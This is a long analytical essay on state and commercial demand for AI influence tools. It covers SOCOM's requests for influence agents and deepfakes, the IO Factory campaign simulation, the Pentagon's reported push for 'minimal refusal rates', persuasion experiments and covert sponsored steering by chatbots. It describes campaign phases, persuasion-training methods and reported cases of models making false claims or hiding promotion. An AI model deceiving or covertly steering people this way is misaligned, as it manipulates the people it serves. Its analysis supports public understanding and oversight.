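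A propagandist also needs a way to write messages, permission to send them, and accounts or advertisements to deliver them. DARPA kept some of this out of INCAS. It dropped SMISC's goal of countering hostile messages, planned to test the tools on populations outside the United States, and required contractors to control the personal information they collected. But these limits applied only to the programme. The Illinois team published its code, and anyone can download it and apply it to other populations for other purposes.

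Detection and persuasion also need different evidence. A detector can work with correlations. If people who distrust hierarchy tend to share posts against the base, an analyst can use that pattern to find the campaign's audience. A persuader needs to know whether the posts changed anyone's mind, because the people who shared them may already have hated the base. Records of who replied to what cannot show this, because nobody randomly assigned who saw each post. The persuader would also have to run experiments, as advertisers do every day.

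### SCL and Cambridge Analytica

SCL Group is the best-known case of military audience research reaching politics. It sold target audience analysis to military clients, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, and its offshoot Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) recounts that Cambridge Analytica used people's social media profiles and activity, especially on Facebook, to build psychological profiles of Americans for targeted advertising. This profiling resembles the military audience analysis that Christopher Wylie described to Canadian legislators.

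SCL's defence work probably gave Cambridge Analytica its general approach, some staff and a good sales pitch. But an important part of the technical method came from universities. The psychologist Michal Kosinski and his colleagues had shown that Facebook likes alone could predict sensitive personal traits (noted in Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026, *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*). DARPA drew on the same line of research. Kettler's presentation cites a later study, co-authored by Kosinski, in which matching advertisements to personality increased purchases.

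Cambridge Analytica's profiling also seems to have done less than the company advertised. *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (2018) found that militarism was one of the easiest traits to infer from what people wrote, but that the two words given the most weight were "xbox" and "man". A campaign looking for militaristic voters could have advertised to men who play video games without profiling anyone, although other traits may have no such obvious substitute. The paper also quotes a CBS News report that the Trump campaign never used the psychological data, mainly because it was new and of doubtful quality. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the company and concluded in 2020 that it had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that some people inside the firm doubted the results.

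The case is therefore good evidence that a supplier with military clients can move into election campaigns, but weaker evidence that it brought a powerful military technique with it. A political consultancy with no defence background could have read the same psychology papers and bought similar data. The supplier may still have done harm, since it profiled people without their consent.

### Asking a model instead of a population

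Language models make studying an audience much cheaper. In "silicon sampling", a researcher has a model answer a questionnaire as an invented person, such as a woman in her thirties, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of invented people. The audience chatbot that RAND discussed would do something similar for a military unit, and military buyers have since asked for models of whole societies.

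Companies are already paying more for this than DARPA did. In July 2026, the startup Simile raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation to build AI "twins" of real consumers (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). The $200 million is about four times what SMISC cost in total. Political campaigns are interested too, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters.

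The most encouraging results concern ranking messages. Ashwini Ashokkumar of Harvard and colleagues gathered 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants for *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants and compared its predictions with 469 real effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the results, about as well as the pooled forecasts of human judges, even for experiments that were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model. But the Australian economist Steve Bickley explained in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A planner could therefore use it to learn which of two messages would probably work better, but not whether either would have a large enough effect to be worth sending.

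Ashokkumar and colleagues tested an obvious harmful use of this skill: whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts that would make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from a set of existing posts. The American officers who ran the campaign against China's vaccine could easily have used such help.

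Adding personas does not always improve predictions of how an audience will respond. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, asked two models to pick the most-clicked headlines from old experiments by the website Upworthy. The models chose the winner 55 and 62 percent of the time when they answered as a generic reader, but only 39 and 42 percent of the time when they answered as a panel of ten people with different demographic backgrounds. This was an exploratory test of one panel, and the panel did better than the generic reader on titles from Reddit.

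Simulated crowds also have the wrong people in them. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated Americans on 100 survey questions. For each real person, they measured the distance to the simulated person with the most similar set of answers. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflected the people whom the simulation represented worst, and divided it by the same figure for each real person's nearest real neighbour:

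coverage gap = (distance from real people to simulated people) ÷ (distance from real people to other real people)

A score of 1 means that the simulated crowd resembles the public as closely as another sample of real people would. The six models in the main test scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a survey of values, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the real totals did better, at 1.16 and 1.25, although access to those totals gave it an advantage. Stronger models scored closer to 1, so the gap may shrink. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

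Models are also poor at predicting individuals, an ability that might have led a propagandist to accept a distorted crowd. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of real Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 for models given no information about the person. The detailed twins were somewhat better at predicting how people would differ from one another, but their answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with the real ones. An earlier study, on which Simile is based, reported much better results for twins built from two-hour interviews. Peng and colleagues note that its data are not public and that it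 calculated correlation differently.

Most of these tests involve Americans, whom the US military may not target. Tests on other populations are more relevant to a military buyer. In one, Bojić and colleagues asked 1,511 Serbians to react to 56 social media posts and had 27 models predict each person's reactions. The models scored 0.29 at telling likes from dislikes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary text-sorting software trained on human reactions scored 0.36. The researchers considered the models too inaccurate for precise individual targeting, but warned that a tool that needs no training data is easy to use in a new country.

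Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave models some of a Taiwanese voter's survey answers and had them predict the rest. The models were right 52 percent of the time overall and 67 percent of the time on party attitudes, but only 23 percent of the time on sovereignty, presumably the subject on which Beijing would most like to change Taiwanese minds. An influence unit using public data and open models would therefore have predicted views on sovereignty least accurately. The Chinese and Russian militaries may have better data than academics do, but apart from the GoLaxy files, there is little public evidence of how either country models foreign audiences.

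### IO Factory

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) went further and simulated an entire influence campaign. In the main runs, 10,000 artificial civilians used an imitation social media platform. Each had a persona, a place in a network of followers, and a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. Another 1,000 agents posed as ordinary users but worked for the campaign, under instructions from a hidden manager. A language model chose the agents' actions and wrote their posts.

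The campaign had ten phases: reconnaissance, narrative design, infrastructure, content production, laundering, integration, amplification, absorption, adaptation and evaluation. During laundering, the agents could relay existing campaign material through other accounts. The manager reviewed progress during adaptation and could send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

Olejnik and colleagues paired each run with another that had the same civilians but no campaign. They measured success as "directional lift":

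directional lift = (change in the average score with the campaign) − (change without it)

They reversed the sign when the campaign aimed to lower the score. If average trust in institutions fell from 6.0 to 5.5 during a campaign against them, but only to 5.8 without one, the lift would be 0.3. Over 13 pairs of runs, the campaigns produced an average lift of 0.132 for support for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. All three were statistically significant.

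The significance shows that the software gives consistent results when rerun, but it is not evidence of how people would react. When a simulated civilian saw a post, a language model rated the post's relevance and persuasiveness. A fixed formula then multiplied the persuasiveness rating by the civilian's trust in the source and several other factors, and changed the civilian's score by the result. The researchers had therefore built in the assumption that persuasive posts change attitudes. In the runs about public institutions, 90 percent of the exposures that the software processed changed a score.

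The formula also seems to leave no room for a message to backfire, since a post in favour of trusting Russia can raise a civilian's trust or leave it unchanged, but not lower it. Yet the anti-racist comic book that Lazarsfeld's bureau tested after the war strengthened some readers' prejudice. The simulation has one operator for every ten members of the public, a ratio few real campaigns could match. Olejnik and colleagues state that directional lift does not estimate real-world persuasion.

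IO Factory is a simulation built mainly for defenders, who can seldom see a real campaign from the inside. It records every instruction, post and exposure, so researchers can study what coordination looks like when each account seems harmless by itself. The paper is also a small example of the lasting influence of public research, as it cites work on bots and coordinated accounts by Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer, who led SMISC's project at Indiana.

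An attacker could use a similar simulation to test versions of a campaign and keep the one that scored highest. But this would select the messages that best suited the simulation's judge and formula. The attacker would still have to try them on real Serbians or Taiwanese to learn whether they worked.

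## Automated influence: what militaries now ask AI suppliers for

A year before Olejnik and colleagues described IO Factory, US Special Operations Command asked suppliers for a similar simulator, along with AI agents to carry out the campaigns rehearsed in it. The request, which The Intercept revealed in August 2025, was part of a long technology wish list that also covered cameras, sensors and directed-energy weapons.

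The officials who wrote the list justified it by saying that service members could not keep up with arguments on the internet and that a purpose-built program could help them "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". They wanted a team of AI agents with specialised roles to "increase the scale of influence operations". For example, one agent might watch for relevant posts while another drafts replies and a third checks the drafts against the commander's aims.

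The software would collect posts, interpret the situation and reply with messages that served the command's objectives. It would also write source material for friendly accounts to cite. A reply that links to an article looks better supported than a claim without a source, at least to readers who don't know that the same program wrote the reply and the article.

Two of the requests are more disturbing. The command wanted the software to "suppress dissenting arguments", but didn't explain how. That could mean burying criticism under hundreds of replies, getting a platform to remove the critics' accounts, or arguing back. The command also wanted access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of anyone trying to counter or discredit its messages, so that the software could tailor its writing to influence that person or group. A profile may be public, but "systems" suggests that the command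 may have had hacking in mind. The description of a critic is also broad enough that it would have covered not only an enemy propagandist but also a Filipino doctor who defended China's vaccine in 2020.

Before launching a campaign, planners would test it on AI replicas of individuals and groups, and eventually on "comprehensive models of entire societies". Current models fall well short of this, judging by the weak results Bojić and Ku got with Serbian and Taiwanese respondents.

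### The command's answer on human oversight

The command's spokesman, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that all its AI comes under a Pentagon framework that requires human oversight and decision-making. He added that the command's online influence work does not target Americans.

The promise of oversight is hard to reconcile with the reason for the request, since people who are too slow to join an online argument can't approve every reply in time. But a spokesman could fairly call it oversight to approve whole classes of message in advance, read a sample afterwards or keep an off switch. In July 2025, RAND found that the authorities for using generative AI in influence work were unclear, and advised the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI-generated output. The command therefore had a general rule, but probably hadn't settled how it applied to a program that posts thousands of replies.

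How much this matters depends partly on the audience. Andrew Lohn, a former director for emerging technology at the National Security Council, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if software misled foreign soldiers about the time and route of a raid. But that kind of deception does not require a model of an entire society. In 2020, General Richard Clarke, who then led the command, said it would need AI for information operations, partly to understand "how the population is thinking". That was two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the command wanted automated help with civilian audiences well before companies sold anything that could provide it. There is no sign that its interest sped up the technology's development.

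### Deepfakes and household devices

The command asked for deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI) before it asked for agents. It first published its wish list in 2020 and added a section on influence in October 2022, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023). The February 2023 version, reproduced in full in The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023), lists "disinformation campaigns" among the technology's purposes.

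In that version, the command asked for a "next generation" of deepfakes to carry messages through unusual channels, and for software to gather data from social and local media. It also asked for a way to "takeover" internet-connected devices, which can include household cameras and speakers, and collect data from people nearby. Influence staff would use the data to learn which messages the local population might accept. The command wanted to use all of this against rivals of roughly equal strength, presumably China and Russia.

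CIA files that WikiLeaks published in 2017 had already described a roughly similar ability to break into devices, but the proposal to use it for audience research was unusual. Advertisers who used this method to learn what people say about their products at home would be committing a crime.

The command invited companies, universities and individuals to send in short proposals for technology that its troops could have within five to seven years, but it did not place an order. The invitation stayed open until the end of 2025. The 2025 list still included deepfakes, perhaps because no supplier had satisfied the command, or perhaps because it wanted something better than it had.

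Government demand did not create deepfakes either. They first appeared in 2017, thanks to cheap computing power and advances in machine learning, and early uses were mostly entertainment and pornography. By 2018, DARPA had reportedly spent tens of millions of dollars on ways to detect them. The Pentagon therefore seems to have funded detection several years before one of its commands asked for deepfake technology.

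Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that deepfakes make people doubt genuine footage as well as fake footage, and so damage democracy whoever makes them. Others accused the government of hypocrisy. The Intercept (2024) pointed out that American intelligence officials were warning that rivals could spread AI-generated content without detection, while special operations forces were asking for fake people that no algorithm could spot. The Modern War Institute at West Point had already responded to the 2023 report by arguing that the charge of hypocrisy needed closer analysis. A government can condemn fake videos aimed at voters and use them to confuse enemy troops without contradicting itself. But the command did not limit its request to enemy troops, which weakens this defence.

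### Who else would buy these features

Most of the features have an ordinary commercial version. The table compares what the command wanted with what three kinds of lawful buyer would probably want. The entries for these buyers are judgements about typical businesses and campaigns, because the buyers have not published comparable lists.

| Feature | Advertiser | Political campaign | Customer-service firm | Version with few lawful commercial buyers |
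|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents that write in bulk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Posts from invented people who hide the sponsor |
| Automatic replies | Yes, about its products | Yes | Yes, this is its main business | Replies to strangers under a false identity |
| Suppressing dissenting arguments | Partly, to push down bad reviews | Partly, to drown out opponents | No, it has to deal with complaints | Silencing one side of a country's public debate |
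| Material for others to cite | Yes, such as sponsored articles | Yes | Yes, such as help pages | Articles that pretend to be independent |
| Messages aimed at individual critics | Partly, for influential reviewers | Partly, for journalists and rivals | Yes, for unhappy customers | Messages based on data taken from a critic's private systems |
| Rehearsal on simulated people | Yes | Yes | Yes, to test its chatbots | Models of a whole foreign society |
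| Deepfakes | Yes, with actors who consent | Sometimes | Sometimes, as an on-screen assistant | A fake recording of a real enemy |
| Taking over household devices | No | No | No | All of it |

State demand is least likely to matter for automatic replies and simulated audiences, because companies have strong reasons of their own to pay for both, as the investment in Simile's artificial consumers suggests. Firms would keep building this software even if the command cancelled its request.

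The software requested for targeting critics could use almost the same AI as a customer-service program. When an angry customer writes in, the program looks up their orders, works out what went wrong and writes a reply to calm them down. Software that targets a critic would also look up a person and write something tailored to them. Unlike the customer, though, the critic did not provide the information and does not want a reply. The military would be paying mostly for access to data and permission to use it, so its money might produce a more dangerous product without much advance in AI.

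Demand for suppression tools extends beyond the United States. If government demand is speeding up their development, local officials in China who want fake accounts to contain scandals may be contributing more than American special forces. Political campaigns are probably the closest commercial counterpart, since they also want to win over an audience while weakening an opponent. The Intercept notes that a 2023 Freedom House publication on repressive uses of AI briefly covered the presidential campaigns of Ron DeSantis and Donald Trump, as well as a fake video of Joe Biden making transphobic comments.

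Other Pentagon offices want more ordinary tools. In March 2025, the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, which commissioned RAND's study of generative AI, published its own requests in *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) 25S5000* (2025). It wanted several tools that an advertising agency could also use: simulations of how a target audience would respond to a message, software that turns text into video without much computing power, and automated ways to score a story's influence and truth. The directorate also asked for a printing press for leaflets and posters, small enough for a soldier to carry on their back, and a device that could direct sound at one person more than 100 metres away. Its section on influence includes nothing about suppressing arguments or targeting critics.

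The directorate also wanted software that would check influence products against Pentagon policy and summarise the legal issues for whoever had to decide whether to approve them. Such software could catch problems that a hurried officer would miss, but it could also encourage the officer to approve a message after reading only the summary. The announcement only invited proposals, and the directorate planned to make awards in the 2026 fiscal year.

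### From wishes to working software

Ghost Machine, the Army's voice-cloning program, is the best public example of an existing AI tool that the military made for influence work. Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024) described a demonstration in North Carolina by a psychological operations instructor who gave his name only as Achilles. On a powerful computer, the program needs 30 seconds to a minute of someone's speech to make a good copy of their voice. In one example, a fictional Chinese commander ordered his troops to surrender. Achilles vouched for the Spanish translation but could not say whether the Chinese one was good.

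Armies have broadcast the voices of collaborators since at least the Second World War, and in the 2010s American special forces played messages from relatives to fighters led by the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. Those speakers had to agree to take part, but with Ghost Machine, a soldier could copy an enemy commander's voice from an intercepted call and convince the commander's troops that he had been captured.

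One contractor, a machine learning expert, designed the program in about six weeks. It runs on commercial AI models and has a free, open-source interface. The main costs were the contractor and Achilles's training. This strongly supports the view that companies lead, because the Army added little besides a purpose. It also shows that a government may need to spend little to turn a commercial product into a tool for deception.

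Instructors use Ghost Machine to teach soldiers what cheap technology can do. Nextgov did not report any use against a real enemy. Getting the voice to its audience is also difficult, so instructors were hanging loudspeakers from drones, including one that a soldier had built from car parts for $40.

There is much less evidence that the military is acquiring agentic systems for influence work. In the summer of 2025, the command added agentic AI to its published technology interests, but DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* shows that the addition concerned unmanned systems, with features such as navigation and target recognition. "Agentic AI" can therefore refer to drones that adapt to their surroundings as well as to programs that argue with strangers online.

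In December 2025, USSOCOM (2025) published a request for information on agentic AI, with replies due by January 12, 2026. It sought software that could make its own decisions and carry out complex tasks with little or no human involvement. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks candidates for agentic AI experimentation* (2025) lists software development, cybersecurity, intelligence gathering and mission planning among the possible uses, but not influence work. The command wanted agents that could understand language, tone and images together, which would help a propagandist but also an analyst reviewing captured videos.

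The request also set one limit on autonomy. In some cases, such as firing weapons, the command would not let the software keep learning while in use, because it might behave in undesirable ways. The published excerpts of the influence wish list include no similar restriction, even though software that learns from replies could easily start provoking outrage because it gets the most attention.

The command invited suppliers to demonstrate their products at a Florida test range from April 13 to 17, 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *SOCOM Invites Third Parties to Showcase Agentic AI Capabilities* (2025). Such events let the command see what is available without committing to buy anything.

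The prototype agreement with Smack Technologies in October 2026 did commit money, up to $7.5 million. The company's product, Omega, helps commanders turn broad objectives into tactics and tasks, and revises the plan when circumstances change. Its chief executive, Andy Markoff, told DefenseScoop that it relies mainly on small specialised models and uses large language models only in a narrow role. That makes it an unlikely tool for writing propaganda. A commander could perhaps use it to schedule an influence campaign alongside other operations, but neither Markoff nor the command has linked it to influence work.

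The largest and vaguest agreements are the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, worth up to $200 million each. They cover agentic systems for national security, but, as Albon reported, the Pentagon did not specify the missions. The contracts are therefore not evidence that it has bought the system on the 2025 wish list.

### The clause about "minimal refusal rates"

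The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a version of its AI with "minimal refusal rates", according to a later document about the company's contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported the request that September, after The Intercept obtained the document by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The lawsuit also produced records on the other three companies, which *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) covers.

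A refusal is a response in which a model declines to do what the user asked. Companies teach models to refuse mainly through post-training, the further training that gives a finished model particular behaviour. They may reward the model for turning down a request to write a threatening letter, for example, and for helping with a stern but lawful one. The refusal rate is simply:

refusal rate = requests refused ÷ requests made

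The refusal rate depends on the requests as well as the model. A model might refuse to translate a terrorist's speech for an intelligence analyst, when that refusal would make more sense for a teenager. A hospital or police force could have the same complaint, so the Pentagon had ordinary reasons to ask for fewer refusals. But asking for a "minimal" refusal rate goes further than asking a supplier to correct mistaken refusals. A customer-service firm also dislikes mistaken refusals, yet it still wants its chatbot to refuse to insult a customer or promise an illegal refund.

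Whether OpenAI agreed to the clause is in dispute. The clause appears in an updated contract, numbered P00003, which expanded the 2025 agreement. OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, that records the company's agreement to an expanded version with that number. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document with the clause was an earlier draft, and that the company rejected the wording and the Pentagon agreed to remove it before anyone signed.

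The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that someone had mixed up the files. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also carried a statement from a Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, that no current contract with OpenAI contained the phrase (*美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI*, 2026).

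OpenAI's account is plausible, since two versions of a contract under negotiation could easily have the same number. Bliss's statement covers only current contracts, while Evans said that OpenAI had never agreed to such language. Publishing the signed text would settle the matter. But Evans also said that the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, whatever OpenAI signed. If his account is right, a supplier can turn down a military request and keep the contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use went much less smoothly.

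The document is heavily redacted, but nothing in the published part suggests the Pentagon wrote the clause for influence work. The four companies' agreements covered logistics, intelligence and "warfighting" in general.

Fewer refusals would still matter if influence staff used the model. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or write the post by hand. An automated system may have to complete many steps in a row, and a refusal at any of them could stop it. If refusals were random and the system never tried again:

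chance of finishing = (1 − refusal rate)^number of steps

If a model refused 5 percent of steps at random and any refusal ended the task, a 20-step task would succeed about 36 percent of the time. At a refusal rate of 0.5 percent, it would succeed about 90 percent of the time. In practice, refusals tend to come at the most harmful steps, and a well-designed system would try again. The example still shows why someone automating a campaign would care more about refusals than someone typing requests one at a time.

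Refusals can also act as a check on bad orders. Senior diplomats objected to the campaign against China's vaccine, but the Pentagon overrode them. A model that refused to write posts about pork in vaccines would have been one more obstacle, although the staff could have written the posts themselves, as they presumably did in 2020.

A model that never refuses isn't necessarily more persuasive. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that generative AI can increase the number and quality of influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. A supplier's refusals also can't stop a determined government. The Chinese operation that OpenAI uncovered ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines, and a government with the right staff could retrain such a model to refuse less without any company's permission.

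## Does state or commercial money do more to raise persuasive power?

Much of the software that governments have asked for, like the system GoLaxy advertised, would study each target and tailor its messages to them. Tailoring hardly helped in one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Several of the researchers belong to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the British science ministry helped pay for the work.

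Across three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a political statement. A model then argued for a position on one of 707 issues, in a text conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the participants gave a second rating. A control group had no such conversation. The researchers calculated:

persuasive effect = (average final rating with a persuasive conversation) − (average final rating without one)

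The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers then varied the models, the instructions and the training to see what raised it.

| Change | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the original training | 1.6 |
| Post-training open models to pick persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| The same post-training on commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
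| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. The best instructions made models 27 percent more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

The successful kind of post-training used a reward model, which scores another model's replies. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations and trained the reward model to predict how much each reply would shift someone's opinion. In later conversations, the main model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This made a small version of Meta's open Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Training models to copy the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

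The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, an ordinary product update, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, but the company was presumably trying to improve the chatbot in general rather than make it better at propaganda.

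The most persuasive models worked mostly by giving people a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but many of the claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with 30 percent of the claims inaccurate. The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from lying, since a model told to invent evidence did no better. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable ones. A military that wants its open messages to be true would have to check them more carefully as its software became more persuasive.

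The weak result for personalisation also calls for caution, because the models had at most a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. A government that had read someone's private messages would know much more. But wrong data can make an appeal less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which compared donation appeals by people and by AI, personalised appeals raised more money in only one of two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones.

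### Better than champions, but not for long

Commercial models have since beaten the best human persuaders that researchers could recruit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested them against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. In a separate test, models and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The models raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence, although the fundraisers' firm had worked for the charity for years.

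The models' lead came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Anyone running fake identities would have to give up most of the model's advantage over skilled humans, because few people would believe that a neighbour had written 300 words instantly. Each persona would still argue about as well as a champion debater, and an operator could run thousands of them.

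The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. A campaign would probably have to keep reaching the same people to sustain its effect.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions, which raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from facts was the weakest of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still added 16 points. The models gained signatures mainly from people who already agreed with the cause, while they changed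 opinions mainly among people who did not. A military that wants fewer people to join an armed group therefore can't rely on how much a model changes opinions in a survey.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The results partly contradict the *Science* study, because telling models to use information made no difference overall but made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. The best instructions may therefore change with each new model.

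In the researchers' first experiment, no model refused to argue its assigned position. The Pentagon would not have needed a model with "minimal refusal rates" for ordinary political persuasion of this kind, though it might have needed one for deception or threats.

### Who can afford it

The expensive part of a persuasive model is the general model underneath, which commercial investment pays for. Adding persuasion training is cheap. Repeating the 56,283 conversations used in the reward-model method would take about 8,400 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate that ordinary persuaders earned in the contest with debaters, paying participants would cost roughly £100,000, plus fees and engineers' salaries. A small state or a political consultancy could afford that. The *Science* team published its code but not its raw conversations, so an imitator would have to collect new ones unless it already had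 some.

Commercial money often does more. A business that talks to customers collects conversations, along with records of which ones ended in a sale. State influence units seldom get such clear evidence of whether their messages worked.

### Advertisements, sales agents and hidden sponsors

Meta was training a model to write more effective advertisements by early 2024. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how the company took old advertisements that differed only in their wording and recorded which version got more clicks. It used these pairs to train a reward model, then trained a small Llama model to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week trial with almost 35,000 advertisers, those who had this model got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those with a model that only imitated good advertisements,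 which would be about 3.2 clicks per 100 views instead of 3, for example.

Clicks are weak evidence of persuasion, and Meta's researchers used them partly because purchases are too rare to train on. But Meta's trial began at least a year before the *Science* team tried its reward model on GPT-4.5, so a company was paying for this sort of training before the best-known government-backed test of it.

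Sales agents come closer to political persuasion, since they hold a conversation and deal with objections. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a Chinese open model that Tannenbaum's company trained on 4.6 million shopping conversations. The final training took a total of 2,240 hours of advanced-chip time, which would cost about $11,000 even at $5 an hour. In a five-month trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6 percent more likely to buy, book or become a sales lead than those who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same tools. Javo did about as well as the sites' own sales staff, at 6 cents per conversation instead of $3.40.

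Tannenbaum sells Javo, and some of the trial's figures are hard to reconcile. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with having no agent, but by 16.9 percent compared with GPT-5.2, which would mean that adding GPT-5.2 to a website cut revenue per visitor by about 6 percent. The margins of error are wide, so this may not have happened, but the size of Javo's lead is doubtful. The trial is better evidence of what companies will pay for than of exactly how well Javo works.

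The Javo trial also suggests that a model can be more persuasive without being less truthful. The company trained Javo not to make claims missing from a shop's catalogue, and auditors found fewer unsupported claims in its messages than in GPT-5.2's. A version without this training scored slightly higher on a sales test, so honesty seems to have reduced Javo's persuasive power a little. A shop has more reasons than a covert propagandist to accept this, since false claims can lead to returned goods and angry customers.

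Some companies may also want to hide who is paying for a message, which earlier seemed to be a mostly military requirement. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Only 22.4 percent of readers chose a sponsored book when they used a search page that put those books near the top, compared with 61.2 percent when they used a chatbot told to promote them. Adding a "Sponsored" label to the chatbot's suggestions made no significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its promotion, 40.7 percent still chose a sponsored book, and few readers noticed any bias.

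The chatbot steered people between books they might have liked anyway, which is easier than changing their politics. It also did not make them value their choice more, since they were no more likely to keep the book when offered a dollar instead. Even so, an advertiser would pay for that much influence and would prefer that customers not notice it.

OpenAI says that advertisements in ChatGPT are labelled, kept separate from the answers and do not influence them, but its advertising business has grown quickly. Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026) reported in March that the American trial had passed $100 million a year within six weeks. By the end of August the pace was $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Both figures project recent sales over a whole year. In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion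 from advertising this year, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*.

ChatGPT's advertising system chooses ads to suit the current conversation. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or let software bid for the results they want. This rewards better matching and measurement, but it isn't evidence that anyone is training ChatGPT itself to persuade.

Advertising also gives a chatbot's owner a reason to keep people talking, because longer conversations leave more room for advertisements. Training a model to do that would not necessarily make it better at changing minds, but it could help a persuader more than better arguments would. The paper on the petition experiments suggests that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to engage at all, since participants had to be paid to take part. Influence units still face that problem,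 which companies with a billion users have largely solved.

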